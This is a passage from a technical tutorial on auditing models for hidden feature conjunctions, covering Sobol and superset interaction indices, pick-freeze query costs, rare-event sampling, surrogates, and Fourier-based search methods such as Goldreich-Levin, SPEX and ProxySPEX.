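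Another solution, used by engineers who study failures, is to analyse whether an event happens instead of analysing the underlying quantity. Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss (2021), in *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis*, give the example of a river behind a dyke. They look for the inputs that influence whether there is a flood, rather than those that influence the water level, as is usual. In the hiring example, the auditor could analyse whether an applicant reaches the top score of 2. This happens only if the applicant passes the skills test and has all three proxies, so the event is an AND of four features. Even with rare proxies, each proxy's total index for this event is about 90%, and the skills test's is 50%.

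The auditor must still find some of these events, and when the proxies are rare, only one random applicant in 2,000 scores 2. *Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples* (2023) warns that sensitivity methods not built for rare events usually perform worse on them. Its method estimates the indices from failure cases alone, with almost no extra computation once the engineer has collected those cases. But it works best for first-order and other low-order indices, and with many inputs it can't reliably estimate the total indices that an audit for conjunctions needs.

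### The choice of output scale

Thresholding a score can create interactions that the score does not have. Il Idrissi and colleagues take the sum of three independent, normally distributed inputs, which has no interactions, and study the event that the sum exceeds a threshold. The event's three-way index rises as the event becomes very rare or very common. A large high-order index for a rare event is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned a conjunction.

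The same problem affects ordinary classifiers. Many compute a logit, which is the logarithm of the odds of a positive answer, then convert it to a probability and then to a yes-or-no decision. Suppose the logit is −10 + 4(P1 + P2 + P3). Each proxy adds 4 to the logit whether or not the applicant has the others. The probability is close to zero for an applicant with no proxies, 0.2% with one, 12% with two and 88% with three. With a 50% threshold, the model accepts only applicants with all three.

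| Output analysed, with fair coin flips | Each single proxy | Each pair | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Probability | 19.9% | 11.5% | 5.6% |
| Yes-or-no decision | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% |

The decision is an AND, although the model only adds up the proxies. If the constant in the logit is −6 instead of −10, the model accepts anyone with at least two proxies. The decision then has a three-way index of 25%, higher than the AND's. Each single proxy also has an index of 25%, and the pairs have indices of zero.

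Statisticians know this problem from regression. *Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions* (2022) explains that a treatment with a constant effect on the log-odds has an effect on the probability that varies from patient to patient, and vice versa. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) calls an interaction "removable" if it disappears when the outcome is transformed. In its simulation of 1,000 cases, the interaction between two variables was significant in a regression on the original outcome but not in one on its logarithm. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) defines "no interaction" separately for differences in probability, for log-probabilities and for log-odds.

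*Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension* measured the effect of output scale in a network that recognised handwritten digits from 784 pixels with 98.5% accuracy on test images. The network's last step, softmax, turns ten raw scores into ten probabilities. The mean dimension of each raw score was between 1.35 and 1.92 under every input distribution tested, while most values for the probabilities were between 3 and 20. The paper's explanation is that softmax exponentiates the scores, which turns sums into products, and products can have high mean dimensions. An auditor who saw only the probabilities might conclude that the network relied on large combinations of pixels, when most of the interaction came from softmax, which is a fixed formula.

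Hard thresholds can have even larger effects. Hoyt and Owen (2019), in *Mean Dimension of Ridge Functions*, study functions of a weighted sum of independent, normally distributed inputs. The mean dimension stays bounded as inputs are added if the function has a limited slope, but it can grow in proportion to the square root of the number of inputs if the function jumps, as a yes-or-no decision does. The weighted sum has a mean dimension of 1, but with equal weights and a threshold that accepts half of all cases, the mean dimension of the decision is about 9 for 100 inputs and 90 for 10,000.

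The right scale depends on the purpose of the audit. An audit of how applicants are treated should use the decision, because a rule that accepts only people with all three proxies treats applicants the same whether the model learned an AND or a sum. Someone who wants to know what the model learned, perhaps to retrain it, should use the logit, which an auditor can compute exactly from the model's probabilities.

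A strict conjunction remains an interaction on either scale. Suppose adding the first proxy changes nothing for an applicant without the other two but raises the score of an applicant who has both. A logarithm or any other one-to-one transformation keeps equal outputs equal and different outputs different, so the proxy still affects only the second applicant. In an additive model, it would have the same effect on both. The auditor needs unrounded probabilities to check this. In the example with a constant of −10, the first proxy raises the probability from 0.005% to 0.2%, which looks like no change when rounded to whole percentages, but the logit rises by 4 points.

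Transforming the output does not help an auditor who sees only yes-or-no decisions. An additive score with a high threshold can give the same decisions as a learned AND for all eight proxy profiles, so no number of queries would tell the two apart.

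## How many model queries does an interaction index cost?

An auditor can estimate the closed and total indices of the whole proxy group with three queries per random draw, regardless of the group's size. Indices that isolate a single interaction take more queries, because the auditor has to mix the features of each set in every possible way and there are many sets to try.

### Swapping features between two samples

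Estimating a closed index directly from its definition takes a very large number of queries. The auditor would fix the postcode, draw many values of everything else, average the scores, and repeat this for many postcodes. *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) gives the number of queries needed to do this for every non-empty subset of d features as 2^d − 1 times the product of the two sample sizes, which are the number of fixed values and the number of draws for each. With 20 features and 1,000 for each sample size, that is about a trillion queries.

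Pick-freeze sampling removes the inner loop. The auditor draws two independent tables of invented applicants, A and B, with N rows each. A third table, M, is a copy of A in which the columns under study come from B. To study the first proxy in the hiring score, one row of each table might look like this:

| Table | Skills test | P1 | P2 | P3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
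| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| M (A, with P1 from B) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rows from B and M share their draw of P1 and are otherwise independent. Given P1, their two scores are independent and have the same expected value, E[f | P1]. The covariance of the scores is therefore the variance of E[f | P1], which is the closed index of P1 before division by the total variance. For any two outputs with the same distribution, half the average squared difference equals the variance minus the covariance, so the auditor can compute the closed index from squared differences instead. The rows from A and M share everything except P1. Half their average squared difference is the variance that remains when every other feature is known, which gives the total index.

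Dividing by V, the variance of the outputs, produces the estimators named after Michiel Jansen:

Tot(S) ≈ (1/2N) Σ (f(A_j) − f(M_j))² / V

Clo(S) ≈ 1 − (1/2N) Σ (f(B_j) − f(M_j))² / V

Both sums run over the N rows. In the hiring score with fair coins, redrawing P1 changes the score only if the applicant has both other proxies and P1's new value differs from its old one, which happens in one row in eight. Dividing half of 1/8 by the variance of 23/64 gives the total index of 17.4% found earlier.

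These formulas are still standard. *A stochastic dose-response framework for environmentally persistent pathogens* (2026) chose them for their numerical stability and low variance, particularly in strongly nonlinear models. It swaps A and B in the formulas, which is correct if the mixed table starts from B, but an auditor who combines the two conventions will swap the first-order and total indices. *Estimation and model errors in Gaussian-process-based Sensitivity Analysis of functional outputs* (2025) recommends the total-index formula because it is never negative and returns zero when the true index is zero. The closed-index formula has neither property. *Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices* proves that no sum of squares can estimate a closed index without bias unless the set contains every feature.

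### Counting the queries

The formulas are the same however many columns the auditor swaps. *Quantifying model prediction sensitivity to model-form uncertainty* (2025) uses the grouped version, in which a whole block of inputs comes from the second sample. For one group, the auditor queries the model on A, B and M, which takes 3N queries. Each further group adds another mixed table, and so N more queries. Measuring every feature separately takes d mixed tables, so all the first-order and total indices together require N(d + 2) queries.

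The same N(d + 2) queries also contain information about pairs. The mixed tables for P1 and P2 differ from each other only in those two features, so comparing them gives the total index of the pair. Then

Sup(12) = Tot(1) + Tot(2) − Tot(12)

because adding the two single-feature totals counts every effect that involves both features twice. This is the same as redrawing P1 and P2 separately for each applicant, multiplying the two changes in the score, and averaging the products. The auditor therefore gets a superset index for every pair without extra queries, though the estimate can come out negative.

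Computing the Sobol index for the interaction of exactly two features also requires the pair's closed index. To estimate it, the auditor adds d tables, each a copy of B with one column taken from A, which raises the total to N(2d + 2) model queries. *Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices* credits both counts to a 2002 paper by Andrea Saltelli.

| Indices | Queries | d = 20, N = 1,000 | d = 100, N = 1,000 |
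|---|---|---|---|
| Closed and total index of one group | 3N | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Superset index of one triple | 8N | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| First-order and total index of every feature | N(d + 2) | 22,000 | 102,000 |
| The same, plus the Sobol index of every pair | N(2d + 2) | 42,000 | 202,000 |
| Superset index of every triple | N(1 + d + pairs + triples) | 1.35 million | 167 million |
| Sobol index of every set | 2^d N | 1 billion | 10^33 |

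*On-line Pick-Freeze Mirror algorithm for Sensitity Analysis* (2025) gives the general rule behind the last row: estimating K closed indices takes (K + 1)N queries, and d features form about 2^d sets. The number of triples grows more slowly but still steeply, from 1,140 for 20 features to 161,700 for 100. At a thousand queries a second, an auditor could measure every triple of 20 features in 23 minutes, but 100 features would take almost two days. Testing sets of four or more features soon becomes impractical unless the auditor can skip most of them.

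### Estimating one interaction directly

Suppose the auditor suspects a particular set of k features. As *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* recounts, Ruixue Liu and Art Owen showed in 2006 that its superset index can be written as the average square of a single contrast. For each row, the auditor takes one applicant and a second draw of the k suspect features, then queries all 2^k ways of choosing each suspect feature from the first draw or the second. All other features stay as they are. For two features with draws a and b, the contrast is

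Δ = f(a₁, a₂) − f(b₁, a₂) − f(a₁, b₂) + f(b₁, b₂)

and for k features the sign is plus when an even number of them come from the second draw and minus when the number is odd. The superset index is the average of Δ², divided by 2^k and by V.

Any effect that lacks one of the k features cancels out of the contrast, because it appears equally often with each sign. In the hiring score, the contrast for the three proxies is 1 or −1 when all three differ between the draws, and 0 otherwise. If the proxies are fair coin flips, all three differ in one row in eight, so the average squared contrast is 1/8. Dividing by 2³ gives 1/64, and dividing that by the variance gives 4.3%. This is the three-way index because the score has no interactions among larger sets that include these proxies.

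*Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices* describes an estimator that multiplies two smaller contrasts and, for four features, needs 7 queries per row instead of the squared contrast's 16. In a test on a product of eight inputs, after accounting for its extra queries, the squared contrast was 15 times as efficient when the superset index was 3.3% and 2,710 times as efficient when it was 0.015%. When an interaction is small, the product of contrasts can still be large in individual rows, with positive and negative values that cancel only on average, while the squared contrast is small in every row. The squared contrast is therefore the better choice for small interactions, which an audit is most likely to overlook.

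### How large a sample does a rare conjunction need?

The error of all these estimates is proportional to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many queries. The number of rows needed in practice depends mainly on how often the feature swaps change the output.

If the three proxies are independent and each occurs in half the applicants, redrawing the whole group changes the hiring score in about 22% of rows. Around 360 rows are then enough to bring the typical error in the average squared difference down to a tenth of that average. If each proxy instead occurs in one applicant in ten, redrawing the group changes the score in only 0.2% of rows, and the same relative accuracy needs about 50,000 rows. With 1,000 rows, the auditor would expect to see two changes, but in about one audit in seven would see none and report a total index of zero. An estimate of zero doesn't show that the model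 ignores the proxies, so the auditor should also report the number of rows and how rare a change the audit could have missed. Making the proxies common in the invented applicants cuts the number of rows needed by a factor of more than a hundred.

Closed indices are much harder to estimate here. The rows from A and M share the skills test, so it drops out of their difference, but the rows from B and M have separately drawn skills tests, which create far more variation than the rare conjunction does. Estimating the proxy group's closed index to within 10% would take more than six million rows.

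*Better estimation of small Sobol' sensitivity indices* solves this with an estimator that makes four queries per row. The auditor takes two applicants who share the proxies and differ in everything else, scores each one before and after separately redrawing their proxies, and multiplies the two changes in score. The skills test's contribution cancels within each change. For the hiring score with rare proxies, about 100,000 rows would then be enough, which means 400,000 queries instead of more than twelve million.

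In the paper's own tests, the gains varied widely. On a function with a mean of 27 and a standard deviation of about 1.2, the new estimator was 4,256 times as efficient as an earlier three-query estimator for an index of 4.8%. Much of that gain came from the large mean, which the earlier estimator handled badly. On a function without this problem, the new estimator was about 5.5 times as efficient for indices of 1% and somewhat less efficient for indices of 16.5%.

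Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation*, confirmed the pattern on two standard test functions and a model of rainfall and river flow, using 5,000 to a million queries. The ordinary pick-freeze estimator did best for closed indices above 0.4, and the four-query estimator did best below 0.1. For auditors who don't know the index's size in advance, they propose a method that fixes the features under study, averages the model's output over ten completions of the others, and corrects for the remaining noise in those averages. This method was reliable over the whole range. A conjunction of rare proxies has a small index, and the usual default estimator performs worst on small indices.

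Another recent method needs no mixed tables. Gamboa, Gremaud and colleagues (2026), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis*, sort a single sample by the value of one feature and pair each case with the next. The paired cases have almost the same value of that feature and unrelated values of the others, so they can serve as a pick-freeze pair. Sorting the same sample by each feature in turn gives every first-order index. With six inputs and 700 queries, the average squared error was about six to nine times smaller than with pick-freeze. The method would also work on a log of past predictions if the logged inputs were independent. But it estimates only first-order indices, which can't distinguish a conjunction from a sum. For a yes-or-no feature, the auditor can instead compare the average scores of cases with and without the feature.

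### Spreading the sample more evenly

Quasi-random sequences, such as the Sobol' sequence, cover the input space more evenly than random draws, which leave gaps and clusters. For smooth functions, the error then falls faster than 1/√N. According to *Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices*, these sequences generally work best on functions dominated by low-order components. A conjunction of rare features has most of its variance in high-order components and jumps instead of varying smoothly, so the gain will probably be smaller.

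Latin hypercube sampling is a simpler way to spread the points. It divides each input's range into N strips of equal probability and takes one value from each. Zhang and Chen found that it modestly improved pick-freeze estimates but did not change the rate at which the error falls. It helped most with first-order indices, because it balances each input separately but not their combinations. It also caused the error of their own ten-completion method to stop shrinking, however many queries they added.

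### Fitting a surrogate first

If the auditor can make only a limited number of queries, they can fit a fast approximation, called a surrogate, to the results and compute the indices from it. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, tested this on a model of material strength with ten parameters. A surrogate fitted to 1,000 runs of the model gave the same first-order and total indices as a Fourier-based method that used two million. Pick-freeze with about 1,000 runs was fairly reliable but had wide error bars. The surrogate was the most accurate option up to tens of thousands of runs. Beyond that, the Fourier method was more accurate, because more sampling reduces random error but doesn't remove the surrogate's approximation error.

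Polynomial chaos is a surrogate that approximates the model as a weighted sum of products of polynomials, chosen to be uncorrelated under the input distribution. Each product involves a specific set of inputs. To compute the Sobol index of a set, each squared weight is multiplied by the variance of its product. The index is the sum of these values over the products that involve exactly the inputs in that set, divided by the sum over all products. Once the surrogate is fitted, even high-order interaction indices can be computed without more model queries.

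Bahr, Poßner and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Image Classification Models Using Generalized Polynomial Chaos*, applied this to a network that classifies defects in weld seams. They altered the brightness, rotation and tilt of one photograph in 1,000 random combinations and fitted the logit of the network's output. Tilt alone accounted for 37% of the variance, the interaction between brightness and tilt for another 16%, and the three-way interaction for 6.1%. In a second experiment, they tested a BMW model that recognises brand emblems by photographing an emblem under 100 combinations of lighting and angle. The interaction between lighting and angle was the largest effect, at 40%.

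The three-way figure for the weld network may be unreliable, because the fit's relative error of 0.057 is almost as large. The polynomials also had a maximum total degree of four. A product of five features has degree five, so any five-way index computed from such polynomials would be zero, however strong the interaction was in the network.

A surrogate can miss a rare conjunction even if it is flexible enough to represent it. If each of the three proxies occurs independently in one applicant in ten, a random sample of 1,000 applicants has a 37% chance of containing nobody with all three. A surrogate fitted to a sample without such applicants has no data on the rule, but its average error may still be very low. With 100 yes-or-no features, a surrogate that includes every interaction up to triples also has 166,751 weights, and ordinary regression needs at least that many queries to fit them.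 Methods that use fewer queries have to assume that most of the weights are zero.

### Sobol indices for images and text

The best-known use of these estimators on neural networks is the attribution method of Fel and colleagues, which explains a single prediction. It lays an 11 by 11 grid over an image and treats each of the 121 squares as a feature, with a value between 0 and 1 that sets how far the square fades towards a flat baseline colour. The method draws sets of 121 values, called masks, from a quasi-random sequence, queries the classifier on the masked images and applies Jansen's formula. With N = 32, this takes 32 × (121 + 2) = 3,936 queries per image. The result is a heat map of total indices.

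Fel and colleagues tested the maps by deleting pixels in order of importance and recording how quickly the classifier's score fell, so a lower result is better. On 2,000 images and a ResNet50V2 network, maps of total indices gave 0.121, while maps of first-order indices from the same method gave 0.170. This difference suggests that interactions between regions mattered to the network, at least under this kind of masking. RISE, another black-box method that uses random masks, gave 0.127 with 8,000 queries, and deleting pixels at random gave 0.235.

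The maps also converged quickly. Fel and colleagues compared maps from smaller budgets with one made from 10,000 queries, this time using a 7 by 7 grid and 500 images. The rank correlation was 0.8 after 1,000 queries, against 0.65 for RISE, and 0.97 after 7,000, against 0.73. The deletion score was the same with 2,460 queries as with 3,936, but worsened to 0.151 with 492. Quasi-random sampling may have contributed to the faster convergence, but RISE is a different method, so the comparison doesn't show by how much.

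A stable ranking of regions is easier to get than an accurate index. Each total index here averages just 32 squared differences. If an interaction changes the output in one comparison out of a hundred, there is a 72% chance that none of the 32 comparisons will include such a change. This hardly matters for a heat map of the main evidence, but the estimate could miss a rare conjunction completely.

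On text, the scores depended heavily on the choice of masks. For film reviews, the masks removed each word with probability one half. Total indices for a BERT model then scored 0.662 on the word-deletion test, where lower is better. This was slightly better than the gradient-based methods but worse than removing one word at a time, which scored 0.531. Fel and colleagues explain that removing half of a review often deletes the words that decide its sentiment. When they kept the same model and changed only the input distribution, by removing far fewer words, their method scored 0.527.

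The method has three limits as a test for spurious conjunctions. First, like any local explanation, it may not reveal a rule that the chosen image doesn't trigger. Second, it masks the squares independently, which satisfies the independence requirement but produces patchy images unlike any photograph. Third, a square whose total index is well above its first-order index must interact with other squares, but the map doesn't show which ones. The queries already made would yield a rough superset index for each of the 7,260 pairs of squares, but testing each of the 287,980 triples would take many more queries.

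In his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) reports that attribution methods of this kind helped people find biases in simple settings but were of little use for understanding models in complex ones. One explanation he considers is that a heat map shows which parts of an image influence a network's output but not which features the network detects there.

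## Can a conjunction be found without testing every subset?

Testing every triple of 100 features separately takes about 167 million queries. If every feature is an independent fair coin flip, the auditor can reuse one sample of inputs for all the sets. Several methods can then find the large interactions without testing each set.

### Interactions as Fourier coefficients

With fair coin flips, each functional ANOVA component is a number, here written c(S), times the parity of S (+1 or −1). Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2025), in *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, identify this number as the set's Fourier coefficient, a quantity that computer scientists have long used to study functions of binary inputs:

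c(S) = the average of f(x) × parity of S, over all inputs x

Since the parity is always 1 or −1, the variance of the component is c(S)², which gives

Sob(S) = c(S)² / Var(f)

A search for large interactions is therefore a search for large Fourier coefficients. In the hiring score, C + P1·P2·P3, the product is 1 for one of the eight proxy profiles, so each of the seven nonempty sets of proxies has a coefficient of 1/8 or −1/8. If the model had 96 more features that did not affect its score, all but nine of the 2^100 coefficients would be zero.

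To estimate one coefficient, the auditor queries random inputs, multiplies each output by the parity of S, and averages the results. According to *A near-optimal Quadratic Goldreich-Levin algorithm* (2025), estimating a coefficient to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² queries, however many features the model has. The auditor can reuse the same outputs for every other set, because only the parities change. For a model with 100 features and outputs between 0 and 1, by a standard probability bound, about 58,000 random queries provide enough data to estimate all 2^100 coefficients to within 0.05, with 95% confidence. But no computer can calculate 2^100 averages, so the auditor still needs a way to decide which sets to check.

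### Discarding whole families of sets

Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin published a solution in 1989. As *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* explains, Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour later interpreted it as a way to learn functions from their large Fourier coefficients.

The auditor chooses a threshold θ, splits the sets into those that contain feature 1 and those that don't, and estimates the sum of the squared coefficients in each group. If the sum is below θ², no set in the group can have a coefficient as large as θ, so the auditor discards the group. The auditor then splits the surviving groups by feature 2, and continues until each group contains a single set.

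Pick-freeze sampling can estimate a group's sum of squares without testing each set in the group, even when there are trillions of them. After splitting on the first j features, each group consists of the sets that combine a particular selection of those features with any of the later ones. The auditor queries pairs of inputs that share all the later features but have separate draws of the first j, multiplies the two outputs by the selection's parity in each input, and averages the results to estimate the sum.

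The squared coefficients add up to the average squared output, which is at most 1 if the outputs lie between −1 and 1. At most 1/θ² groups can therefore reach the threshold at any stage, or 64 groups for θ = 1/8. *Approximating Sumset Size* (2021) states that, for yes-or-no functions, the final list will with high probability include every set whose coefficient is at least θ and no set whose coefficient is below θ/2. *Preserving Randomness for Adaptive Algorithms* (2016) describes a version that takes on the order of (n/θ²) log(n/(δθ)) queries, where n is the number of features and δ is the chance of failure.

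For an AND of k features in a model with n features, the coefficients have size 2^(−k), so the work needed to find it is roughly n × 4^k. Doubling n slightly more than doubles the work, but each extra feature in the conjunction quadruples it. With 100 features, n × 4^k is 6,400 for a three-way conjunction and about 105 million for a ten-way one, ignoring constants and the logarithmic factor.

Better methods can reduce this growth but not eliminate it. Suppose a model's output changes for only one combination of values of ten yes-or-no features. Even an auditor who knew which ten features mattered would need up to 1,024 queries to find that combination, and about 500 on average. The total number of features, n, matters much less. An AND of k features is a decision tree of depth k, and *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (2017) gives a method for learning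 trees of that depth. The method's query count grows as 4^k × k², but only with the square of the logarithm of n.

Parity is much easier to find when the auditor can choose the queries. A parity of any size has a single large coefficient, and the same work shows that on the order of d log n chosen queries identify a parity of at most d features. An auditor can also find the parity from random examples without errors by solving linear equations. But if some answers in these examples are wrong at random, computer scientists believe that no efficient method exists, and some cryptographic schemes rely on that assumption. An auditor who has only a log of past decisions may face a similar problem, because the effects of other features, or features missing from the log, act as noise.

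The search also works on trained networks. *Interpreting Training Aspects of Deep-Learned Error-Correcting Codes* (2023) applied it to a neural network that encodes 100-bit messages, using at most 800 queries out of 2^100 possible inputs. The estimate converged quickly for the part of the code that was a parity, while another part had several equally large coefficients. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2025) used an extended version to look for groups of neurons that act together. This version recovered the importance of each input exactly on a known function of four binary inputs, while eight standard attribution methods had errors of 0.03 to 0.11 on a trained network. But the comparison favours the extended version because the paper defined importance as a sum of squared Fourier coefficients.

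### SPEX

The Goldreich-Levin search chooses each round of queries using the answers to the previous round. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) fixes all the queries in advance, so a language model can process them in parallel. The method explains one input text at a time, with its words or sentences as the features. Each query masks some of these features and records the model's output, such as the logit for a positive review. Since each feature is equally likely to be kept or masked, the squared coefficients divided by the variance are Sobol indices of the model's response to masking.

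SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, works in three steps:

1. **Masking.** The method draws eight random masks and forms all 256 combinations of them, then applies a Fourier transform to the 256 outputs. The result is 256 numbers, or bins. Many parities are indistinguishable on so few masks, so each bin contains the sum of a huge number of coefficients. If only a few coefficients are large, most bins contain at most one of them.
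2. **Decoding.** To find out which set is responsible for a large value in a bin, the method repeats the queries with certain features flipped from kept to masked, or the reverse. The coefficient of {P1, P2, P3} changes sign if an odd number of these three features flip, and keeps its sign otherwise. The signs from different flips therefore identify the set. The flip patterns come from an error-correcting code of the kind used in digital communications, so the method can recover the set even if smaller coefficients in the same bin corrupt some of the signs.
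3. **Subtraction.** The method uses three independent groups of bins. Once it identifies a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from every bin that contains it, which may leave another coefficient alone in its bin. It repeats this until it finds nothing new.

With 100 features, the method uses 40 flip patterns and 31,488 queries in all. With 1,000 features, it uses 43,008 queries. The hiring score has only nine non-zero coefficients, which would rarely share a bin, so the method should find the conjunction even among 96 irrelevant features. It would fail on an AND of ten features, because the 1,024 equal coefficients would fall about four to a bin and the decoder is designed for sets of at most about five features.

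Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews with DistilBERT (a small text classifier) and on two question-answering datasets, HotpotQA and DROP, with the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. They measured faithfulness, the R² between the model's outputs and the predictions from the recovered coefficients on 10,000 new random masks. The additive methods in the table give each feature a single weight, while the exhaustive methods fit every interaction up to a chosen order.

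| Task and features | Number of features | SPEX | Best additive method | Best exhaustive method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, words | 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| | 128–255 | 0.82 | 0.63 | too slow |
| | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | too slow |
| HotpotQA, sentences | 8–15 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| | 32–63 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | too slow |
| DROP, words | 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
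| | 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.48 | too slow |

Under fair-coin masking, the R² of the best additive fit is the sum of the first-order Sobol indices, and interactions account for the remaining variance. For reviews of 128 to 255 words, that remainder is roughly 37%, and SPEX recovers about half of it. For the longest DROP passages, 45% of the variance remains unexplained, which could easily include the effect of an undetected conjunction.

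One case study by Kang and colleagues comes close to a spurious conjunction. They gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model gave the wrong answer 92% of the time. SHAP, a widely used method that gives each feature one score, attributed the error mainly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a four-way interaction between those two words, "pulling" and "lever". A follow-up paper, *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026), reports that replacing "trolley" with a synonym such as "tram" made little difference, but replacing all four words brought the failure rate close to zero. This suggests that the model recognised the familiar puzzle from a combination of words. Replacing the words in pairs and triples would show whether the model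 needs all four.

Agreement with human judgement is harder to interpret. HotpotQA labels the sentences needed to answer each question, and SPEX recovered more of these than competing interaction methods did. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) accepts the evidence for faithfulness but points out that the human labels are flat lists. They record which sentences matter but not how those sentences combine, so the labels can't confirm that an interaction is right.

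### ProxySPEX

Querying a large model tens of thousands of times per input takes a lot of compute. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal et al., 2025) cuts the number of queries about tenfold by assuming that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that a large interaction usually comes with large interactions among subsets of its features.

ProxySPEX queries the model on random masks and fits gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. Gradient boosting adds up many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. An exact formula converts the trees into Fourier coefficients, and ProxySPEX keeps the largest, typically about 200. It can then refit these coefficients to the original outputs if that improves predictions on held-out data.

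Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n queries, which is about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 features. They tested DistilBERT on film reviews of 256 to 512 words, Llama on questions about DROP passages of the same length and HotpotQA examples of 64 to 128 sentences, and CLIP on captioned photographs with 60 to 85 features (words and image patches). The main text names 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama, but the appendix names a 3-billion-parameter one. On average, faithfulness was about 15% to 25% higher than with a sparse additive regression. SPEX often did no better than that regression with equally few queries. The total time needed to reach a given faithfulness fell by a factor of about three for DistilBERT and five for CLIP. This was a smaller reduction than in the number of queries, because fitting the trees also takes time.

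Modelling interactions isn't always worth the extra evaluations. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the attention heads, small components of a language model, that an 8-billion-parameter Llama needs for mathematics. An additive method that searched all 1,024 heads with 300 evaluations did about as well as ProxySPEX, which searched 96 heads with 500. But ProxySPEX was given only a tenth of its original number of evaluations, and the goal was to find important heads, which doesn't require knowing how they combine.

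### Are interactions really sparse and hierarchical?

Recent measurements on language models support sparsity. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) extracted the interactions for 20 random inputs per model and dataset, and found that the vast majority were close to zero. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the largest 3% to 5% of interactions were enough to reproduce the model's outputs on masked inputs with little error. These results suggest that a model can be described compactly, but they don't rule out a small spurious conjunction, because leaving out an interaction that carries 1% of the variance would barely affect the fit.

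Sparsity also depends on which terms are used to write the function. A conjunction of ten features takes one AND term but 1,024 parities, while a parity of ten features takes one parity but 1,023 AND terms. Kang and colleagues use parities because small errors in the outputs then cause only small errors in the coefficients, whereas AND terms can amplify them. However, long conjunctions are not sparse when written in parities.

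The evidence that strong interactions involve few features is partly circular. Kang and colleagues tuned their decoder for sets of up to five features because most of the strong interactions they saw involved fewer than five, but a decoder tuned this way will seldom return larger sets.

To test for hierarchy, Butler and colleagues took 20 examples each from the review and photograph tasks and ran SPEX until its faithfulness exceeded 0.9. They listed the feature sets with the largest coefficients, removed one feature at a time from each set, and counted how often the remaining set was also on the list. The average rate was above 80%. This measure can overstate hierarchy, because a single feature scores 100% whenever the empty set is on the list. In their own example, a list of the empty set, two single features and one pair scores 87.5%, even though only one of the pair's two features is on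 the list by itself. A high rate may therefore reflect many single features more than any hierarchy among interactions.

The hierarchy assumption holds for an AND of fair coin flips, where every subset of the features has the same Sobol index, but fails for parity, where only the full set has an index above zero. A greedy search might measure single features first, then test only pairs whose members passed a threshold, then only triples whose pairs passed. It would find the AND if the threshold were low enough, but would stop at the first step for parity. Tree surrogates have the same weakness because they choose each split by how much it reduces the error, and no single split helps with parity. In simulations with ten random five-way parities and no smaller interactions, Butler and colleagues found that boosted trees performed poorly.

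A search can also miss rare conjunctions. When each of three proxies occurs in one applicant in ten, each has a first-order index of only 0.9%, so a search that discards single features below 1% would miss their AND. Masking avoids this problem because it keeps every feature half the time, which gives all subsets of an AND equal weight. This may be one reason Butler and colleagues saw so much hierarchy in language models, so their result may not carry over to tabular data with rare features.

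A greedy search is much safer if it uses superset indices. Every component that includes all three proxies also includes any two of them, so the superset index of a triple can never exceed that of a pair inside it. If a pair's superset index is below 1%, the auditor can discard every larger set that contains the pair without missing any interaction above 1%. All the single features and pairs pass this threshold under parity, where their superset indices are 100%, and in the AND with rare proxies, where the single features have 90% and the pairs 81%. The queries used to estimate the total indices also give the superset indices of pairs, so the auditor needs extra queries only for triples whose three pairs all passed. This search doesn't need the hierarchy assumption, though sampling error can still hide a rare conjunction.

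### Newer surrogate methods

If a surrogate misses a conjunction, it will give that interaction a value of zero, with no sign of the error. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called ProxySHAP. The method estimates Shapley and Banzhaf interactions, which average the joint effect of a set of features over different selections of the other features. Like ProxySPEX, it fits boosted trees to the model's outputs. It can then estimate the interactions in the part of the outputs that the trees failed to predict, and add them to the estimates from the trees.

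Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and the leading regression method, often by several orders of magnitude. Many of the tabular models were themselves boosted trees, which favours a tree surrogate, but the advantage also held for neural networks. The correction step was less reliable. Thies and colleagues prove that its variance can grow as n^(k−1) divided by the number of queries, where n is the number of features and k is the order of the interaction. They recommend it mainly for models with fewer than 30 features, or when the number of queries is much larger than n^(k−1). For triples among 100 features, that means far more than 10,000 queries. Without the correction, ProxySHAP assigns an interaction of exactly zero to any set of features that never appears together on one path through a tree. An auditor with many features and few queries therefore still has to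 rely on the interactions the trees learned.

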